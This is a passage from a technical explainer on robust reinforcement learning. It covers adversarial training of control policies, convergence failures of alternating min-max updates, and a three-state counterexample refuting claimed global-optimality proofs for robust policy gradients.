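Each adversary adds an action to the agent's, at up to a quarter of the agent's maximum strength. The algorithm picks one adversary at random at the start of each episode and updates the agent and the adversaries together after each batch of episodes.

In theory, this objective is the same as with one adversary. If every φ_i attained the true minimum, all n terms and their average would equal the robust value of θ. The population can help only because adversaries do not attain the minimum in practice, and those that start from different random parameters are likely to find different attacks.

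In the most informative experiment, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs. An agent trained with a single adversary earned a high return against its own adversary but did very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained with three adversaries held up in the same test. Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that single-adversary training had found "a poor local optimum". The experiment shows that the single-adversary agent's robust value is far below the return reported at the end of training, but it does not show whether the agent is at a local optimum of any objective.

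For each robot, they also tested the agents in eight environments with altered friction. The table lists returns averaged over these environments and ten training runs. Domain randomisation, in the last column, trains agents to maximise the average return over randomly varied masses and frictions.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
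| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries clearly helped the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For the four-legged ant, five adversaries did no better than one. These results are averages over test environments, so high returns in some environments can offset a low return in another. The paper has no theorem, and Vinitsky and colleagues write that they lack "a compelling theoretical understanding of why multiple adversaries are helping".

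### Which description fits which method?

Panaganti and Kalathil list these four papers among the works without guarantees in their introduction, but mention local convergence in their conclusion. The proofs in the four papers compare as follows.

| Method | Substitute for the worst case | What the paper proves | Covers the tested networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | One learned adversary | No convergence result | No |
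| Derman and colleagues | Weighted average of environments | Convergence to near a local maximum of the average | No, only a linear critic |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Lowest of three simulated outcomes | Contraction, and a gap bound for value iteration | No |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Several learned adversaries | No convergence result | No |

The introduction is more accurate than the conclusion, which credits the two adversarial methods with a theorem they do not have. The conclusion is correct about Derman and colleagues if "local optimum" means an optimum of the average and the neural versions are excluded. Mankowitz and colleagues instead proved a global bound for an idealised algorithm, and did not prove local convergence for the network they trained. Panaganti and Kalathil are more precise in their survey of related work, where they say only that Derman and colleagues provide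 no *global* convergence guarantees.

Mankowitz and colleagues mention an earlier convergence proof for a worst-case objective. It comes from a 2018 paper, by some of the same researchers, that trains robust options (actions that extend over several steps) by policy gradient and proves convergence to a locally optimal solution. Derman and colleagues add that the proof covers only the actor's updates.

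### Why alternating training can cycle

The missing theorem for adversarial training is hard to prove, because alternating updates can fail to converge even in very simple problems. In the example of the robot in the wind, let θ, between −1 and 1, be how far the robot leans north, let φ, between −1 and 1, be the strength of the wind from the north, and suppose that J(θ, φ) = θφ. Then J is positive when the robot leans into the wind and negative when it leans with it. For any θ, the worst wind blows at full strength in the direction the robot leans, so the robust value is −|θ|. The best policy is therefore to stand upright, at θ = 0.

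Now suppose each player trains to its optimum while the other stays fixed. Against a north wind, φ = 1, the agent learns θ = 1. The adversary responds with φ = −1, the agent switches to θ = −1, and the adversary returns to φ = 1. This cycle repeats forever, and every agent it produces has a robust value of −1, the lowest possible.

Small gradient steps do not fix this. If both players update at the same time with step size η, each update multiplies θ² + φ² by 1 + η², so the pair spirals outwards until it reaches the limits. If they take turns with small steps, they circle the solution without approaching it.

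The proof of the stationarity theorem fails here. It relies on a limit to how much the agent's updates can raise J in total, and the adversary's updates remove that limit by lowering J again. In the wind example, J swings between 1 and −1 in every round, and the agent's gradient never shrinks.

Training does converge if the adversary finds the exact worst case before every small update of the agent. The agent then performs gradient ascent on the robust value −|θ| itself, and θ comes within one step of 0. Neural methods can approximate this by training the adversary much longer than the agent in each round, but this requires more simulation and doesn't guarantee that the adversary has found the worst case.

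Another remedy is to randomise. A robot that leans fully north or fully south with equal probability in each episode has an expected return of 0 against any fixed wind. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the most general form of the problem optimises over such probability distributions of policies, and that an equilibrium between two fixed policies does not always exist. For example, if the robot could only lean fully one way or the other and the wind always blew at full strength, whichever direction was chosen second would win.

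*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) trains the agent as the leader in a Stackelberg game, where the leader commits first and the follower, here the adversary, responds. The paper's policy gradient method has convergence and stability guarantees from earlier work on such games. But to keep the problem solvable, the adversary optimises a weighted combination of two extreme scenarios for the agent, so these guarantees do not bound the gap in robust value.

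### What counts as a local optimum for two players?

With two players, a local optimum has competing definitions. A pair (θ*, φ*) is a local Nash equilibrium if no small change of θ raises J while φ* stays fixed, and no small change of φ lowers J while θ* stays fixed. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed a different definition in 2019, the local minimax point. With the agent maximising first, as here, φ* must still be the worst choice in its neighbourhood, but θ* must do at least as well as nearby policies only after the adversary has made a small adjustment in response to each of them.

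An invented function separates the two:

J(θ, φ) = θ² + 4θφ + φ²

With φ fixed at 0, J equals θ², so any move away from θ = 0 raises it, and (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium. If the adversary readjusts, its best response to θ is φ = −2θ, and J becomes −3θ², which is highest at θ = 0. So (0, 0) is a local minimax point and also the global solution. J has no local Nash equilibrium, because for every fixed φ the agent can gain by moving.

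The robust value of a policy is calculated by choosing the worst environment after the policy is fixed, so local minimax is the more suitable definition for robust training. Whether gradient training reaches a local minimax point depends on how fast the agent and the adversary learn relative to each other. In the example, simultaneous updates with equal step sizes spiral away from (0, 0), but they converge if the adversary's step size is ten times the agent's and both are small.

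Under both definitions, J(θ*, φ*) can overstate the policy's robust value, because φ* is the worst choice only among its neighbours and a distant φ may be far worse. Single-player training doesn't have this problem. Even when it ends at a poor local optimum, the return measured there is still the policy's true return. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' exchange experiment fit the two-player pattern, since they did well against their own adversary and badly against others.

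Finding local solutions is also harder with two players. For a smooth objective with one player, the number of gradient steps needed to reach a small gradient does not depend directly on the number of parameters. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2020 that finding an approximate local equilibrium of a max-min problem is PPAD-complete when the constraints tie the two players' variables together. The problem is then as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. They also proved that for any method that only evaluates J and its gradients, the number of evaluations needed can grow exponentially in at least one of the basic quantities, such as the dimension or the inverse of the allowed error. These are worst-case results, and a robot simulator may be much easier, but they rule out a general guarantee that two-player methods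 find local solutions as quickly as gradient ascent does with one player.

### A problem in which every stationary point is an equilibrium

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) examines whether alternating training works when the objective has no bad stationary points. It uses the linear-quadratic problem, a standard model in control theory. The objective here is a cost, so the agent minimises it and the adversary maximises it.

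Their main example has a single number x as its state:

x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t

The agent chooses u = −Kx and the adversary w = −Lx, so each policy is one number. The cost of a step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The minus sign means that disturbances are expensive for the adversary, which takes the place of a limit on their size. Inserting both policies gives x_{t+1} = m·x_t with

m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

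The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1, since x then shrinks towards zero. Without any control, x grows 2.7-fold in every step. For a stable pair and a starting state of 1, the costs form a geometric series with the sum

C(K, L) = (1 + K² − 2.0736L²)/(1 − m²)

The equilibrium is at K* = −5.4957 and L* = 0.8834, where m is about 0.36 and the cost is about 34.0. Under standard conditions, every stationary point of such a problem is a Nash equilibrium, even though C is neither convex in K nor concave in L. Alternating training would therefore solve the problem if it reached any stationary point.

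Zhang, Hu and Başar started it from K = −4.6 and L = 0, which looks reasonable because m = 0.63 and the cost is 36.7. They then kept K fixed and let the adversary improve. As L rises from 0, m rises to 1 at L ≈ 2.47. There the denominator of C goes to zero while the numerator is still about 9.5, so the cost grows without limit. The adversary has no best response, and each gradient step pushes L further towards instability. This happened even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. Once the system is unstable, the cost is no longer well defined and learning cannot continue.

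### The robust stability condition

A starting policy must therefore do more than stabilise the undisturbed system. To destabilise it, the adversary needs an L of size at least (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)/0.15. The robust stability condition requires, in this example, that an L of that size costs the adversary more than it gains:

1 + K² < 2.0736 · ((1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)/0.15)²

For K = −4.6, the left side is 22.2 and the right side is 12.6, so the condition fails. For K = −6.6, the left side is 44.6 and the right side is 49.1, so it holds. Without disturbances, every K between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the system, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 do so robustly.

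For systems with many state variables, Zhang, Hu and Başar state the condition through a matrix equation or, equivalently, as a bound on the H∞ norm, which measures how strongly a system can amplify disturbances. The norm must be below 1, so that the sum of squared outputs stays below the weighted sum of squared disturbances. In the example, it is about 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. When the condition holds, the adversary's problem has a finite optimum, and exactly one stable L attains it.

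The alternating scheme can fail even from a robustly stabilising start. From K = −6.6, the adversary converged within its 100 updates to the best response L = −2.5606, with a cost of 54.1. The agent then trained against this fixed L. The disturbance term subtracts 2.0736 · 2.5606² x² ≈ 13.6x² from the cost per step, which is then about (K² − 12.6)x². K passes the equilibrium value of −5.50 without stopping, because −5.50 is the best response to L = 0.88, not to L = −2.56. Once |K| falls below 3.55, the cost per step is negative, and the agent lowers its total cost by letting x grow. The total cost goes to minus infinity as K approaches about −2.92, where m reaches 1. Zhang, Hu and Başar report that tiny steps lead to the same result if the agent updates for long enough.

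### A double loop with a global guarantee

Their remedy is to let the adversary finish and the agent take only one step. Each round of the double-loop algorithm has two parts:

1. In the inner loop, L starts from a value that keeps the system stable, such as 0, and gradient steps on the cost bring it to the best response L(K).
2. In the outer loop, K takes a single gradient step against L(K).

Both loops use the natural policy gradient, which here divides the ordinary gradient by a measure of how large the states become. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that if the first K satisfies the robust stability condition and the step size is below a stated limit, every later K does too. The sequence then converges to K* at a rate of 1/N after N outer steps. The inner loop converges faster, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

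In the example, the largest permitted step size from K = −6.6 is about 0.018. The first outer step then moves K to −5.78 and lowers the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0. The second moves K to −5.66 and lowers the cost to 34.3, close to the optimum of 34.0. Unlike the alternating scheme, the algorithm never trains the agent for long against an outdated adversary.

This result guarantees convergence to a global optimum at a known rate, which is much stronger than anything proven for the four neural methods. It assumes exact gradients, whereas gradients estimated from samples would be noisy. It also requires a robustly stabilising initial policy. If the initial policy is only stable, Zhang, Hu and Başar propose taking gradient steps to lower its H∞ norm below 1. They did this starting from K = −4.6, and afterwards even alternating single updates between the players converged. In their other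 simulations, simultaneous and one-step alternating updates mostly worked from robustly stabilising initial policies. Some runs with several adversary updates per round failed from such policies, and no theorem yet separated the cases that worked from those that failed.

A reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. The exact failures also do not apply to Pinto and colleagues' robots, because a maximum force and limited episode length keep the return finite. However, a milder version of the problem seems to occur in nonlinear systems. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Such an adversary can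 make training unstable and the final policy less robust, so they constrain both players during training to keep the system stable.

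## When must a policy that training cannot improve be the best one?

In the linear-quadratic problem, every stationary point is an equilibrium, so training only has to reach one. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar property if the policy is a table of action probabilities and training can start in every state. The return is not a concave function of the table, but a policy that no small change improves is still optimal. From 2022 on, several papers claimed to extend this result to robust problems. Some of these extensions hold, but a three-state counterexample has since refuted the most general ones.

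### Gradient dominance

Consider a single environment and a policy stored as a table π(a|s). One measure of how far the policy is from stationary is the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy π′:

G(π) = max over π′ of Σ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) · ∂V_π/∂π(a|s)

The sum runs over all states and actions. G is zero at a stationary policy and positive everywhere else. The return has the property of gradient dominance if there is a constant D such that, for every policy π,

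V* − V_π ≤ D · G(π)

If G is zero, the gap must then also be zero, so every local optimum is as good as the best policy. A proof that G approaches zero therefore also bounds the optimality gap.

Agarwal and colleagues proved this for ordinary tabular problems with D = 1/((1 − γ) · min μ), where μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s and the minimum is over all states. The proof compares two weighted sums. The advantage A(s, a) of action a in state s is the expected return from taking a once and then following π, minus the expected return from following π throughout. The weight d_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in s, with later steps discounted.

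1. The gap is the sum of the advantages that the best policy π* collects, weighted by how often π* visits each state. It is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_{π*}(s) · max over a of A(s, a).
2. The derivative of the return with respect to π(a|s) is d_π(s)/(1 − γ) times the expected return after action a in s. Inserting this into the definition gives G(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s) · max over a of A(s, a). This is the same sum, but weighted by the states that π itself visits.
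3. The first step of an episode alone ensures that d_π(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), and d_{π*}(s) is at most 1. Changing the weights therefore increases the sum by a factor of at most D.

Intuitively, if π is not optimal, then π* visits some state where a better action exists. Training sometimes starts in that state, so the gradient reflects the better action.

With γ = 0.9 and 100 equally likely starting states, min μ is 0.01 and D = 1/(0.1 · 0.01) = 1,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10 then requires G to be at most 0.0001. For the cart-pole, which has 100 million table entries, D is at least a billion. If some state is never a starting state, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This is how Agarwal and colleagues' chain with a distant reward can have a tiny gradient and a large gap.

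### Ties between worst cases

The robust versions of this result are all stated for minimising cost, so from here on lower values are better and the worst case is a maximum. Values still range from 0 to 10 when γ = 0.9 and each step's cost is between 0 and 1.

If a single environment P is the worst one for π, the ordinary proof still applies. The best robust policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost in P, so the robust gap of π is no larger than its gap in P alone, which is at most D · G(π).

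The difficulty arises when two environments tie for the worst. The worst-case cost then usually has a kink, where it has no gradient, as the robust value does at θ = 1.5 in the earlier two-environment example. The set of subgradients replaces the gradient, and it contains the gradient in each tied environment and every weighted average of them. A policy is stationary if at least one subgradient offers no direction of improvement, so G(π) becomes the smallest value over all subgradients. Two gradients that point in opposite directions can average to zero, even though each alone would lead to a better policy.

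*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) proved gradient dominance for an uncertainty set in which such ties do no harm. In its contamination model, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R, and with probability R the adversary can choose any state. The constant D is the same as in the ordinary problem and depends only on where training episodes start. A designer who can reset the simulator to any state can therefore train from all of them, even if the real system always starts in the same one.

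For this model, Wang and Zou proved that subgradient steps on a tabular policy converge to a global optimum. They gave no convergence rate for this method, but a smoothed version needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³ to get within ε of the optimum. They also extended the method to work with only samples from the nominal model, and again proved global optimality for tabular policies.

The contamination model, however, is unusually simple because the adversary always picks the same state, the costliest one, whatever the agent just did. This adds the same amount to the cost of every action, so it does not affect which action is best. Apart from that constant, the costs are those of the nominal model with future costs multiplied by 1 − R. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, concluded that the best robust policy is the best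 ordinary policy for the discount factor γ(1 − R). For γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, an engineer could get the same policy by training in the nominal model with a discount factor of 0.81.

### The claim for general uncertainty sets

Wang and colleagues wanted a method for much broader sets. Their algorithm has two loops:

1. The inner loop searches for an environment in which the current policy costs within ε_t of its worst case.
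2. The outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy in that environment and then moves to the nearest table of valid probabilities.

The tolerance ε_t shrinks by at least the factor γ in each round, so early rounds need less computation. For convex rectangular sets, the inner loop can use gradient steps on the transition probabilities. The adversary's problem for a fixed policy also has gradient dominance, so these steps find the worst case to any desired accuracy.

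For the outer loop, Wang and colleagues measured stationarity with the Moreau envelope, a smooth substitute for the kinked objective. Its value at a policy π is the minimum, over all policies π′, of the worst-case cost of π′ plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between π and π′. If the envelope's slope at π is small, some policy near π is nearly stationary. Their central theorem bounded the optimality gap by a constant times this slope. They used this bound to guarantee ε-optimality after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, for any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, as long as the inner loop finds the worst case accurately enough.

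The experiments compared the algorithm with robust dynamic programming on randomly generated problems of three sizes, with 50 instances of each. The errors fell to zero. But all the uncertainty sets were rectangular, so the tests could not reveal a failure with non-rectangular sets.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues extended the claim to problems with constraints in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024). One such problem is driving efficiently while keeping a safe distance in every environment of the set. The usual approach adds the constraint violation to the cost with a weight and minimises the sum. They showed that this can trap training at a poor local minimum, because the gradients of the two terms can cancel. They instead set a target for the cost and minimised whichever was larger, the excess over the target or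 the constraint violation. Each step then follows only one of the two gradients, which was supposed to prevent the cancellation.

### A counterexample with three states

Kitamura and colleagues (2026), a team with the same first author, refuted both claims. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and an uncertainty set of only two environments. Each action leads to a fixed next state:

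| State and action | Next state in environment 1 | Next state in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, action a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₁, action a₂ | s₊ | s₁ |
| s₂, action a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₂, action a₂ | s₂ | s₊ |
| s₊, either action | s₂ | s₁ |

Environment 2 is environment 1 with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. Leaving s₊ incurs a cost of 1, and all other costs are 0. Episodes start in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

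Suppose the policy always chooses a₂. In environment 1, an episode that starts in s₂ stays there at no cost. One that starts in s₁ moves to s₊, incurs a cost of 1 a step later, discounted to 0.9, and then stays in s₂. One that starts in s₊ incurs a cost of 1 immediately. The expected cost is 0.45 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.505, and by symmetry it is the same in environment 2.

A policy that always chooses a₁ never enters s₊, so it incurs a cost only if the episode starts there. Its cost is therefore 0.1 in both environments. No policy can avoid this cost, so 0.1 is the optimum, and always choosing a₂ has a gap of 0.405.

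Yet a₂ is a strict local minimum: every other policy close to it costs more. Suppose a small probability x is shifted from a₂ to a₁ in state s₁ only. In environment 1, this sometimes delays the trip through s₊ by a step, and the cost falls by about 0.04x. In environment 2, s₁ is where the agent rests at no cost, and a₁ moves it to s₂, from which a₂ leads through s₊. Because the agent spends most of its time in s₁, the cost rises by about 7.33x. A shift in s₂ instead lowers the cost slightly in environment 2 and raises it sharply in environment 1. For any mixture of these shifts, the average of the two costs rises by about 3.64 per unit of probability shifted, and the worst case rises at least as fast.

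Changing the policy in both states at once does not help until the change is almost complete. The next table gives the worst-case cost when the policy chooses a₁ with the same probability in s₁ and s₂.

| Probability of a₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.505 | 0.577 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

In between, a₁ keeps returning the agent to the state from which a₂ leads through s₊, so the agent incurs cost repeatedly. The cost falls below 0.505 again only when the probability of a₁ exceeds about 0.95.

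Kitamura and colleagues also proved that if training starts at the policy that always chooses a₂ and uses a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves by more than 3η. A step that raises the probability of a₁ in s₁ makes environment 2 the worst case. The next step follows the gradient in environment 2, which lowers that probability and may raise the probability of a₁ in s₂. That makes environment 1 the worst case again, and the cycle repeats. The gradients therefore cancel over several steps, even though each step follows only one of them.

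Episodes start in every state, so poor exploration does not cause this failure. Each environment on its own has gradient dominance with D = 100. In environment 1, G is about 0.04 at the trapped policy, so the bound D × G limits the gap to about 4, and the actual gap is 0.405. For the two environments together, G is zero, so D × G is zero for any constant D and cannot reach 0.405.

Training no longer gets stuck at always choosing a₂ if the adversary may choose the next state separately for each state and action, as in an sa-rectangular set. That policy then has a worst-case cost of about 4.79, because the adversary can send the agent to s₊ again and again. Action a₁ never leads to s₊, so a small shift towards a₁ lowers the worst-case cost in either state. The best policy is still to choose a₁ in every state, with a cost of 0.1, so rectangularity makes this problem easier without making the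 best policy more cautious.

### Where the proofs failed

The appendix to the 2026 paper locates an error in each of the earlier proofs. Wang and colleagues needed an upper bound on a sum that multiplies changes in the policy by the negative of the gradient. They replaced each change with the largest one. Costs are never negative, so neither are the entries of the gradient, and the sum therefore multiplies each change by a number that is zero or below. Replacing a change with a larger one can then lower the sum but never raise it. For example, replacing 0.2 with 0.5 in 0.2 · (−3) lowers the product from −0.6 to −1.5. The resulting "upper bound" on the gap is never positive, so it can only be correct for a policy that is already optimal.

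The other proof correctly shows that, for each tied environment separately, the gap is at most D times the value of G in that environment. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues then assumed that the smallest of these values equals the smallest value over all weighted averages of the gradients, but the latter can be smaller. For example, if the gradients are −1 and 1 and x can be anything from −1 to 1, the largest product of x with either gradient is 1, while the product of x with their average, 0, is always 0.

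The 2024 paper now opens with an erratum that acknowledges this error and states that the paper's main result, the guarantee for the constrained algorithm, is incorrect. The conference proceedings still contain Wang and colleagues' original abstract, which claims convergence to a globally optimal policy in tabular robust problems without mentioning any restriction on the uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues list two more papers that relied on the same belief, one by Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) on sets that are not rectangular and a 2024 follow-up by Wang, Xu, Ho and Petrik. The counterexample is small enough to check by hand, so it holds whichever reading of the older proofs is right.

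### No efficient algorithm for finite sets

Kitamura and colleagues proved that no algorithm can efficiently escape such traps in general, unless P = NP. When the uncertainty set is a finite list of environments, finding an ε-optimal policy is NP-hard for every ε below γ³/(2(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9, this threshold is 3.645 on a cost scale from 0 to 10. So, again unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy whose cost is within even a third of the scale of the optimum.

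The proof encodes a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause names three variables and the value it wants for each, and one match is enough to satisfy it. The encoding works as follows:

1. There is one environment for each clause. It sends the agent from the starting state to a state for that clause.
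2. There the agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to a state for that variable.
3. In the variable's state, the agent chooses true or false. A choice that satisfies the clause leads to a state that is free forever, and the other choice leads to a state that costs 1 in every step.

All environments share the variables' states, so the policy must choose there without knowing which clause will apply. If some assignment satisfies all clauses, a policy that follows it has a worst-case cost of 0. If none does, the more probable choice for each variable under any policy gives an assignment that violates some clause. In that clause's environment, the agent reaches the costly state with a probability of at least one half. The cost begins after three steps and adds up to 0.9³ · 10 = 7.29, so the policy's worst-case cost is at least half of that, or 3.645. An algorithm that always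 found a policy with a gap smaller than 3.645 would therefore decide 3-SAT.

The classical hardness result, cited in the discussion of rectangularity, concerns how hard it is to evaluate a policy when the uncertainty set is complicated. Here evaluation is easy, because one can compute the policy's cost in each environment on the list and take the largest, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding a good policy. The proof that this is hard needs a new environment for each clause, so it does not show that problems with only two environments are hard.

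Even with sa-rectangular transitions, a finite list of possible cost functions makes the problem NP-hard. The threshold is lower in this case, about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. With several robust constraints, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard. This rules out the efficient algorithm for constrained problems promised in the 2024 paper.

### When the property survives

Kitamura and colleagues also found two conditions under which gradient dominance holds for robust problems, with the same D as in the ordinary case. Both still require that training can start in every state. Each condition prevents the gradients of tied environments from cancelling at a suboptimal policy.

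A policy that training cannot improve must be the best one under one condition: each policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities, though several cost functions may tie for worst. A weighted average of the gradients for the tied costs is then the gradient of an ordinary problem with the same transitions and the averaged costs, so the proof for a single environment applies. Transition probabilities cannot be averaged in this way, as the example of the machine with an uncertain breakdown rate showed.

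The alternative condition is that, among the environments tied for worst under a policy, there must be one in which the expected cost after every action, in every state, is at least as high as in the others. Suppose that an action improves on the policy in this environment. The policy has the same cost in all the tied environments, so the action improves on it in the others as well. Shifting the policy towards that action therefore lowers the cost in all of them, and no average of their gradients can cancel this improvement.

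| Problem | Gradient dominance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular transitions | Yes | One environment is worst for every action |
| r-rectangular transitions | Yes | One environment is worst for every action |
| Penalty that makes the worst case unique | Yes | No ties |
| Uncertain costs, known transitions | Yes | Only costs can tie |
| s-rectangular transitions | Open | Neither condition holds in general |
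| Finite list of environments | No | Counterexample with two environments |
| sa-rectangular transitions, finite list of cost functions | Not with a D of polynomial size, unless P = NP | NP-hard |

Wang and Zou's theorem still holds because the contamination set is sa-rectangular. The double-loop method's guarantee also still holds on sa-rectangular sets, although it now relies on the new proof. Some problems with known transitions and uncertain costs, such as imitating an expert's behaviour, do not look like robust problems at first.

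The penalty in the third row applies when the adversary moves away from the nominal model. For example, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty and a free choice of transition probabilities in each state, the worst case raises the nominal probabilities of costly next states by a uniquely determined amount, so no two models tie for worst. A strong enough quadratic penalty works even for convex sets that are not rectangular. But the guarantee then applies to the cost minus the penalty, and a policy that is optimal by this measure may be suboptimal in worst-case cost without the penalty.

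The open row matters because Wang and colleagues presented their method mainly as one for s-rectangular problems. Their proof is invalid there too, but nobody has shown that the conclusion is false. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it is true, and they give an s-rectangular example that violates both conditions and still has gradient dominance. One action keeps the agent in a zero-cost state, the other leads to a state that costs 1 at every step forever, and the actions' effects are swapped between the two environments. The best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The two environments have equal expected cost at exactly that policy and their gradients cancel, but no better policy exists. The question is less pressing for anyone who only needs to solve an s-rectangular problem, because dynamic programming already finds an ε-optimal policy in polynomial time.

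### How many updates does the guarantee require?

Where one of the conditions holds, the guarantee covers the best policy that training passes through, after a number of updates proportional to

|A|⁴ · |S|² / (ε⁴ · (min μ)⁴ · (1 − γ)¹⁸)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Each update requires an exact subgradient, so a worst-case environment has to be known for every policy along the way. Four of the eighteen factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from D, and the other fourteen come from the bounds on how steep and how sharply curved the cost can be. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10¹⁸.

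With two actions, 100 equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9 and a target gap of 0.1, the bound is about 4 · 10³⁷ updates. By the formulas given earlier, robust dynamic programming needs 72 rounds for the same accuracy if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The bound is an upper limit, and the experiments on random problems suggest that training may be far faster. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on ε, which is worse than in ordinary problems, can be improved. For problems small enough for a table, the theorem is therefore useful mainly because it excludes bad local optima, since the bound is too large to help decide when to stop training.

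### Policies that are not tables

The proof of gradient dominance relies on being able to improve the action in one state without changing the actions in other states. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a change that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another. This can create local optima even without an adversary.

A class of policies can contain the optimal policy and still have bad local optima, as a variation on the counterexample shows. Suppose a fair coin, tossed at the start of each episode, decides which of the two environments applies. This is an ordinary problem with six states, one for each combination of coin result and position. If the policy is a table with six rows, the problem has gradient dominance. Now suppose the policy's formula uses the position but ignores the coin. The cost of such a policy is the average of its costs in the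 two environments. Always choosing a₂ again costs 0.505, and any small shift towards a₁ raises the average by about 3.64 per unit of probability. Always choosing a₂ is therefore a strict local minimum, although the same formula can represent the optimal policy, which always chooses a₁ and costs 0.1.

Restricting how a policy may change within a single state has a similar effect. In the earlier example with two peaks, let θ be an action between 0 and 10 and J(θ) its reward. A policy that always takes the action θ can get stuck at the lower peak, where θ = 2 and the return is 3. If the policy were instead a table of action probabilities, training could move 1% of the probability directly from action 2 to action 8, which raises the return to 3.06, and then keep moving more.

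The robust policy-gradient theorems reflect this limit. Wang and Zou's formula for the gradient of the worst-case cost applies to any policy that changes smoothly enough with its parameters, including suitable neural networks, but their proof of global optimality covers only policies stored as tables.

Some results for very wide networks do guarantee convergence to the global optimum. In *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved this for a variant of proximal policy optimisation, a common policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their proof assumes that sufficiently wide two-layer networks represent both the policy and its action values. In such a network, each weight has to move only slightly during training, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The network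 can then adjust its outputs almost as independently as if they were entries in a table.

This requires strong assumptions. Networks of this type must be able to represent the action values of the policies that arise in training, with weights close to their random starting values. The states that the best policy visits must also be sufficiently common in the training data, which plays the same role as requiring min μ to be positive. Networks used in practice usually have more layers, and their weights move further from their starting values. The theorem also covers only a single environment. Extra width can at best let a network represent any policy that a table can, and the three-state counterexample already uses a tabular policy, so extra width would not remove it.

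## What does a guarantee for the learned policy say?

Robust least squares policy iteration, which Panaganti and Kalathil proposed in 2020, replaces the table with a linear formula. It estimates the robust value of the current policy, switches to the policy that looks best according to that estimate, and repeats, without following a gradient on the policy. They proved a bound on the optimality gap of the resulting policies. This is a guarantee for the learned policy, but its assumptions exclude almost every problem people apply reinforcement learning to, including the paper's own test problems.

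### The algorithm

Let Q(s, a) be the robust value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The algorithm approximates it by

Q(s, a) ≈ φ(s, a) · w = φ₁(s, a)w₁ + … + φ_n(s, a)w_n

The designer chooses the features φ₁ to φ_n in advance, and training adjusts only the weights w. For the cart-pole, a feature might be a function that is high when the pole leans about five degrees to the right and low otherwise. A few hundred such features can replace 100 million table entries, though they cannot represent every table.

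Training alternates between two steps:

1. Evaluation: the program collects transitions in the nominal model and adjusts w until φ · w approximates the robust value of the current policy π_k.
2. Improvement: the next policy π_{k+1} takes, in each state, the action with the highest φ(s, a) · w.

The improvement step can change the action in every state at once, so it does not need a path of gradually improving policies from π_k to π_{k+1}. Most of the difficulty is in the evaluation step.

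### Why the worst case breaks the usual calculation

During evaluation the policy is fixed, so the action can be dropped from the notation. Without an adversary, the value of each state equals the reward plus the discounted average value of the next states:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p°(s′) V(s′)

Here p° is the nominal distribution over next states. (The paper uses α for the discount factor γ.) A formula with a few hundred weights usually cannot satisfy this equation in every state. Least-squares methods instead look for weights at which the formula equals the best least-squares fit to the equation's right-hand side, computed with those same weights. Both sides are linear in w, so finding the weights means solving n linear equations with n unknowns, which a computer can do directly.

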